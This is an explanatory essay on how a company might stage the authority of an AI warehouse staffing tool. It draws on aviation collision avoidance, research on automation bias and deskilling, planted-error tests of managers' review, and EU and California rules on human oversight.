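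The designers of Auto-GCAS followed three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots can switch the system off. If it kept interfering with their missions, they might do so, and it would then prevent no collisions.

The engineers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up at their own limit of comfort, to find out what they would regard as interference. They measured this limit as time left before impact rather than height. Auto-GCAS has to wait until pilots would no longer consider its action premature, but start while the aircraft can still clear the ground. The engineers called the time between those two points the "nuisance budget". Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move towards each other as the system prepares to act, so that it doesn't surprise the pilot.

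Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms did most to earn the pilots' trust. The pilots also valued the system's record in tests, the arrowheads, and a manoeuvre that matched their own training. *An examination of factors related to pilot acceptance behaviors*, a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots, found a strong link between how useful they considered the system and how they used it. Interviews and surveys can't establish how much each feature contributed to trust, but the evidence that the system works is more direct. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while *Auto GCAS*, a page by the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

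The staffing tool could have a nuisance budget too. Suppose sorting will back up at 18:20 and a packer needs four minutes to get there, so must leave by 18:16. If the log shows that managers who move a packer in this situation nearly always do so by 18:13, the tool has a budget of three minutes. It could act at 18:14, which would give managers time to decide for themselves and still get the packer there before the queue forms.

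The comparison is limited because a pilot almost never intends to hit the ground, while a manager who hasn't moved anyone by 18:14 may have a good reason. The manager therefore needs to be able to veto the staffing tool's decision until the tool acts on it. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots may fly more aggressively if they expect the system to save them. A manager might similarly stop watching the queues if she expects the tool to step in.

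### Two frameworks from 2026

Recent frameworks give more general advice about how much authority to grant. Trumpler and colleagues distinguish an agent's authority, the decisions it is allowed to make, from its autonomy, how independently it makes them in practice. Their method gives each task a continuous autonomy score based on delegation, consultation and collaboration. A company can recalculate the score throughout the system's life and might find that a tool has become more independent even though nobody changed its permissions.

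The score was only weakly linked to costs when tested in the simulated supply-chain game described earlier. That test doesn't show what score is safe for a warehouse, or whether companies that track the score have fewer failures.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a framework for delegating tasks to AI agents. They recommend stricter controls on irreversible actions and more intensive oversight where results are hard to verify. They also borrow "span of control" from research on organisations, and ask how many agents one person can supervise without becoming exhausted or missing too many errors. In the warehouse, a manager who can supervise a tool that moves individual packers may not be able to supervise three more that control breaks, conveyors and loading docks.

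The framework is a proposal, not an experimental result. Its advice on irreversible actions makes sense even without experimental evidence, because a mistake does more damage when nobody can correct it. Span of control, meaning how many AI agents one person can supervise, needs testing, because studies of managers supervising people may be a poor guide to it.

### A plan for the staffing tool

The following plan covers one kind of decision, moving a single packer to sorting or back. Its numbers are invented, and a company should replace them with figures from its own log. At every stage, ordinary code enforces the same limits:

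- At least eight people stay in packing.
- Nobody leaves packing in the 20 minutes before a lorry departs.
- The tool makes no more than four moves an hour, and moves no one more than twice in a shift.
- It never takes the last first-aider, or the last person with spill training, out of an area.

A move counts as bad if the packer finds too little work in sorting to justify the walk, or if packing falls behind its target within half an hour. Someone other than the tool's developers checks every move against these criteria until the last stage.

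| Stage | What the tool may do | Extra condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move a packer after the manager approves | By the review rule, her approval costs more than it saves |
| 2 | Carry out a half-hourly batch after she approves it | She opens at least 95% of batches before approving them |
| 3 | Act after three minutes unless she vetoes the move | Unanswered moves are bad no more often than those she opened |
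| 4 | Act at once and report every move | Alerts flag at least 90% of the bad moves found across all the company's buildings |
| 5 | Act at once and report exceptions | None; somebody checks one move in ten, chosen at random |

At each of the first four stages, the tool must make at least 200 moves over at least 40 shifts, with no more than four bad moves. If its true rate of bad moves were 5%, and one bad move didn't make another more likely, it would have less than a 3% chance of staying within that limit. The 40-shift minimum is needed because bad moves often come in groups.

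The 5% limit is stricter than the review rule requires. Suppose a bad move costs $40, review costs $2, and the manager catches 40% of bad moves but also rejects 10% of good ones, losing $5 on each good move rejected. The review rule would then allow the tool to act alone if no more than about 15% of its moves were bad. But at that rate, packers would suffer from about one move in seven and might soon stop cooperating.

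The tool goes back one stage if five of its last 50 moves were bad. If its true error rate is 2%, a given set of 50 moves has a 0.3% chance of triggering this rollback. If the rate has risen to 15%, the chance is 89%. The tool goes straight back to giving advice if anyone is hurt during a move, the tool breaks a fixed limit, a data feed fails, or the vendor changes the software. Any manager on duty can also send it back with one switch, without having to give a reason first.

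Only a named operations director can restore the tool's authority. After a failed data feed, she can do so once the feed works again. After a software change, the new version has to start at stage 1, because the 200 good moves came from the old one. Once a month, the company should switch the tool back to advice only for an ordinary shift, to check that the switch works and that the managers can still run the floor themselves.

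## Checking that human review works and meets the law

The plan for moving packers depends on the manager's review during its first three stages. Her acceptance rate won't show whether that review works, since managers B and C in the earlier example accepted proposals at the same rate but caught very different shares of the errors. The table compares three teams in a case where 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. Rejecting 50 proposals at random would let through 95% of the errors on average.

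| | Advice accepted | Right decisions | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects exactly the wrong 50 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Rejects 50 at random | 95% | 90.5% | 5% |
| Rejects nothing | 100% | 95% | 0% |

Counting correct decisions doesn't solve the problem, because a team that rejects nothing still gets 95% of them right. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of tools that help judges estimate whether people will reoffend, gives a similar example. If fewer than 5% of people arrested reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending will be right more than 95% of the time.

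Frequent refusals are also weak evidence that human review works. Judges often override these tools' recommendations, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found limited evidence on when overriding makes decisions better or worse. Most of the tools use older statistical methods.

### Why people stop checking

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of research that predates language-model advisers, Parasuraman and Manzey trace two related problems to how people divide their attention. Complacency means checking a system less than its reliability warrants, usually because other work competes for the operator's attention. Automation bias can make a manager overlook a jam because the tool didn't report one, or send three packers to sorting on the tool's advice when she could have seen that the belt was empty.

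Complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as beginners. Practice didn't eliminate complacency, and training and instructions didn't prevent automation bias. Some people followed wrong advice after looking at the information that contradicted it. A company therefore can't rely on reminding managers to stay alert.

A more recent trial with a language model had a similar result. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received sound advice on all six cases and scored 84.9% on average. The others received advice with deliberate errors on three of the cases and averaged 73.3%. The trial was small, and part of the gap may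 have arisen because the second group lacked good advice on those three cases rather than because the bad advice misled them.

Automation bias isn't inevitable, however. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk-assessment tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A company has to measure how its own managers respond.

### Losing the skill to check

Even an attentive reviewer needs to know what a good decision looks like. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge pointed out that automation removes the practice that keeps operators skilled, but they still have to step in when something unusual goes wrong. They then need more skill than they did when they ran the plant by hand, yet they get less practice as the automation improves.

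Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs that doctors lost skill after they began using image-recognition software to look for growths in the bowel. Their study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. It compared examinations done without the software in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

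People who start work with an AI system may never learn the skills they need to review its output. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use a language-model assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't. The largest gap was on questions about finding faults in code, which a reviewer needs to be able to do. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who let it do the work. The experiment measured learning in one short session, so it can't show what happens over a career.

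Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or having them practice on a simulator if that wasn't feasible. The monthly advice-only shift in the warehouse plan gives the manager only some of this practice, because the tool still proposes every move. She should also plan an occasional quiet shift without seeing any proposals. If her own plans get worse from year to year under similar conditions, her ability to review the tool's plans is probably declining too.

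### Testing review with planted errors

A company can measure the catch rate by mixing a few deliberately wrong proposals with the real ones and counting how many of the wrong ones the managers reject. Airports test baggage screeners this way. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then shows the screener a message saying it was a test.

Nobody should carry out a planted error. If the tool can act on approval, ordinary code has to block any proposal marked as a test. A recommend-only tool needs more care because the manager arranges the move herself. When she accepts a planted proposal, her screen and handheld should immediately display "This was a test. Don't move anyone." She might go to packing without touching the screen, so a colleague on the floor who knows the schedule should be ready to stop her. The colleague can also cancel the test if the evening becomes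 difficult.

The company should plant only errors that would do little harm if these safeguards failed, such as sending two packers to a sorting area that doesn't need them. It can test for dangerous mistakes, such as removing the last first-aider, by having managers review a recording of an old shift. The managers will know it is an exercise, so they may do better than they would on a real shift.

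The best planted mistakes are modelled on past ones in the log. Most planted mistakes should contradict something the manager can check in time, such as a queue she can see or a lorry on the dock schedule. If she misses one she had no way to detect, that shows her review doesn't protect against that kind of error, but it doesn't show whether she was paying attention.

Planting too many errors makes review seem more effective than it is. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If 5% of the 80 proposals in a shift are already wrong, one planted error raises the number of wrong proposals from four to five, which is unlikely to change how carefully managers check. Running 60 tests at one planted error per shift takes 60 shifts.

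The company should tell managers and their representatives in advance that it will run tests, roughly how often, and what prevents test proposals from being carried out. It should promise to use the results to improve the review process, not to punish individuals. Managers shouldn't know which proposals are tests until they have responded. The screen should then point out the clue to the error and explain that the error was deliberate. Otherwise managers may lose faith in a sound tool, as people did in the forecasting experiments after seeing a model make mistakes. Announcing the tests may make managers more careful than usual, so the measured catch rate is more likely to be too high than too low.

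### Reading the result

Suppose managers reject 15 of 60 planted errors, a catch rate of 25%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true catch rates that fit this result at 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.25, n = 60 and z = 1.96, the range is about 16% to 37%. In the earlier example in which a wrong move cost $400, review was worthwhile only if the manager caught at least 29% of the wrong proposals. The test can't show whether review is worthwhile in that case, because 29% lies within the range. Even 240 tests with the same catch rate would narrow the range only to 20–31%, which still includes 29%.

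The same caution applies to comparisons. If managers catch 20 of 60 after a screen redesign, the improvement could easily be due to chance. Catching 30 of 60 would be much better evidence that the redesign helped.

As with the ordinary log, the analyst should compare the catch rate with how often managers reject sound proposals under similar conditions, and count unanswered tests separately.

If six managers take ten tests each, and one catches all ten while the other five catch one each, together they catch 15 of 60. The Wilson range is too narrow here because it assumes that the tests are independent.

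If the catch rate is too low, the company can try the remedies described earlier, such as sending fewer proposals or adding a fixed rule. Until one of these works, a tool whose authority depends on the manager's review should return to an earlier stage.

### Other signs in the log

Planted errors are too rare to reveal a problem quickly, so the analyst should also watch for signs in the ordinary records.

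| Sign | What may be wrong | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The manager accepts a 100-word card after three seconds | She didn't read it | She had looked at the floor and already chosen the same move |
| She accepts ten proposals within a minute | She is clearing a backlog | She considered them together as one plan |
| She accepts just as many proposals when a scanner is offline | She ignores warnings about missing data | She checked the queue herself |
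| She gives the same reason for every refusal | She is filling in the form without thinking | The same problem keeps recurring |
| Two managers who separately review the same proposals refuse different ones | At least one of them is guessing | They know different parts of the building |

A short decision time is good evidence that a manager didn't read the card, but a long one doesn't prove she checked anything, since she may have been talking to a driver. Real faults are useful tests that nobody has to set up. If a data feed sent false counts for two hours last Tuesday, the analyst can see which managers noticed and how long they took.

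### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends mainly on what a system is for. Article 14 (amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) covers how providers design and supply these systems. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Article 26 (European Commission's *Article 26* page) covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A company that builds its own staffing tool may be both a provider and a deployer.

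| Providers must | Deployers must |
|---|---|
| Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Enable those people to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias | Use the system according to its instructions, and tell affected workers and their representatives before using it at work |
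| Enable them to ignore, override or reverse its output and to stop it safely | Monitor it, and if it may pose a risk as the Act defines it, suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities |
| Build in oversight measures, or identify ones that the deployer can put in place | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |

An operator who has the right to refuse but only six seconds to decide may lack the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires. But neither article sets a minimum catch rate or a minimum time per decision. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. The duty to keep overseers aware of the bias may also achieve little by itself, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that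 instructions don't prevent it. Results from planted errors would give a company better evidence than a training certificate, though they might not satisfy a regulator.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For systems in the fields listed in the Act's Annex III, including employment, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

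### When a staffing tool is high-risk

Point 4(b) of Annex III covers systems intended to make decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, promotion or dismissal. It also covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers, or to allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". In May 2026 the Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which explain how it interprets these words. The draft may still change, and courts will have the final say on what the Act means.

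Calling a tool "recommend-only" doesn't take it out of the high-risk category. According to *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a system can be intended to make decisions even if a person formally takes them, provided that the person relies significantly on its output. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises the general position that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from the high-risk classification, so providing it can't exempt a system from that classification.

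Under the draft, day-to-day choices that don't materially alter a worker's rights or obligations, such as when to take lunch during a shift, don't count as decisions about the terms of work. Allocating tasks by neutral, job-related facts also falls outside point 4(b). A tool that forecasts parcel volumes, counts the people in each area and proposes moving three people would therefore probably not be high-risk, especially if the manager chooses which three.

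### Adding data about individual workers

Managers may want the tool to use more data about the people it proposes to move, as did the Amazon manager who complained that the software couldn't tell Henry from Henrietta. Under the Commission's draft, the kind of data matters a great deal.

| What the tool uses to choose a worker | Probably high-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Whether he is on shift and available | No |
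| How close he is to the sorting area | No |
| Whether he holds a permit the task requires, such as for a forklift | No |
| How many parcels he usually sorts in an hour | Yes |
| How punctual he is, or how often he declines a move | Yes |
| His age | Yes |

Using Henry's and Henrietta's training and record at the task, as suggested earlier, could therefore bring the tool under point 4(b). Using a required qualification probably would not, but using their speed probably would. A bad back is harder to classify. It may prevent someone from lifting heavy parcels, but a lasting condition can count as a disability, and the draft's list of neutral criteria excludes anything that EU discrimination law covers.

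The Act exempts some Annex III systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. A tool that rates each packer doesn't qualify for this exemption if its ratings count as profiling, according to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high-risk AI*. Profiling includes automated processing that evaluates someone's work performance, reliability or behaviour.

The European Commission's *Employment* page gives an example similar to a warehouse. A logistics company's scheduling system ranks workers by punctuality, ratings and how often they accept shifts, then gives the best shifts to the highest-ranked. Workers lower down may get fewer shifts and less variable pay. The Commission considers this system high-risk. Moving a packer for an hour has much smaller effects, but according to the draft, repeatedly giving someone the less valued tasks can hold back their career.

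The company should ask how much the personal data would add. If the faster sorter clears 20 more parcels in an hour, the manager can usually get that gain by choosing him herself from a list of qualified people. She can still be unfair, and ordinary discrimination law applies to her choices.

Collecting data about managers can also change a tool's classification. The European Commission gives another example, a system that tells couriers where demand will be high. It falls outside point 4(b) partly because couriers can ignore the tips without penalty and the company keeps no record of who did. The override log recommended earlier is such a record. Using the log to find faults in the tool is different from having the tool score managers by how often they refuse its recommendations. The draft treats a system that assesses workers for declining tasks as evaluating their behaviour. A company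 that wants to stay outside the high-risk category should keep the log separate from performance reviews and take legal advice before using software to rank managers.

### When a score counts as a decision

EU data-protection law may apply even if the AI Act's high-risk rules don't. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice considered who makes such a decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

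After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, about the data behind her score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without that ruling, the agency could say that the lender had made the decision, but the lender wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

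Sending a packer to sorting for an hour will rarely affect the packer significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. A productivity score could, if managers nearly always follow it when they decide whose contract to renew. If the article applies, the employer needs a legal basis such as a law or the worker's explicit consent, and often has to let the worker contest the decision and ask for human intervention. SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, so a court would have to work out how the ruling applies to an employer that both produces the score and makes the decision. But a manager's signature is unlikely to help the employer much if the records show that she approves every score within seconds.

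### California's law on dismissals

California has passed a narrower law on similar lines, Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate the result or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. The employer must also give the employee written notice.

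This is more specific than a general requirement to keep a person involved, because it states what the reviewer must examine and what happens if the check fails. But the statute doesn't define "primarily", so employers can't be sure when the duty begins.

The law doesn't cover staffing moves. A bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. But the new law could apply if a warehouse disciplined a packer because the staffing tool rated him slow. The law's definition of an automated system includes statistical models that produce scores or recommendations, so the tool wouldn't need to be a language model to qualify.

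### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that these policies can do harm. He examined 41 of them and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight. If so, requiring human review makes a system look safe enough to use but leaves its faults in place. Vendors and public agencies can then adopt faulty tools and point to the reviewer when somebody objects.

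Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as a promising alternative to relying on individual reviewers, who tend to take shortcuts.

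One reply is that some people catch mistakes. About 10% of the judges in the bail study improved on the algorithm when they overrode it, and the better half of the Zalando managers' interventions made money. A manager can also see problems that an institution couldn't have foreseen when it approved a staffing tool, such as a lorry breaking down months later. These examples show that review can be useful, but not that any particular company's review is. Without a test, it is hard for a company to provide the evidence Green demands.

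Defenders of the AI Act can add that it doesn't treat human oversight as a substitute for a sound system. Article 14 presents oversight as a way to reduce risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The Act as written is therefore less open to Green's objection, but a company can still buy a poor tool for a use outside the high-risk category and rely on its managers to make up for the tool's faults.

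Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human in an automated system can take the blame for a failure despite having had little control over what happened. She compares this person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the system's reputation and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts stressed the operators' errors although confusing controls and displays had contributed to them.

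Operators are sometimes at fault. A manager who has 90 seconds, a clear warning and full authority to refuse shares responsibility for the result if she approves the move without looking. If nobody ever held her responsible, she would have less reason to check. Elish's argument doesn't rule this out, since it is about people who are blamed more than their control over the system justifies.

Planted errors can help separate the two cases. Suppose a manager approves a move that leaves packing short of workers just before a lorry departs, and her boss wants to discipline her. If other managers caught 55 of 60 similar planted errors, with the same screen and time to decide, she may have been careless. If they caught only 15, most of her colleagues would probably have approved the move too, and the company should change the tool or the review process before it blames her.
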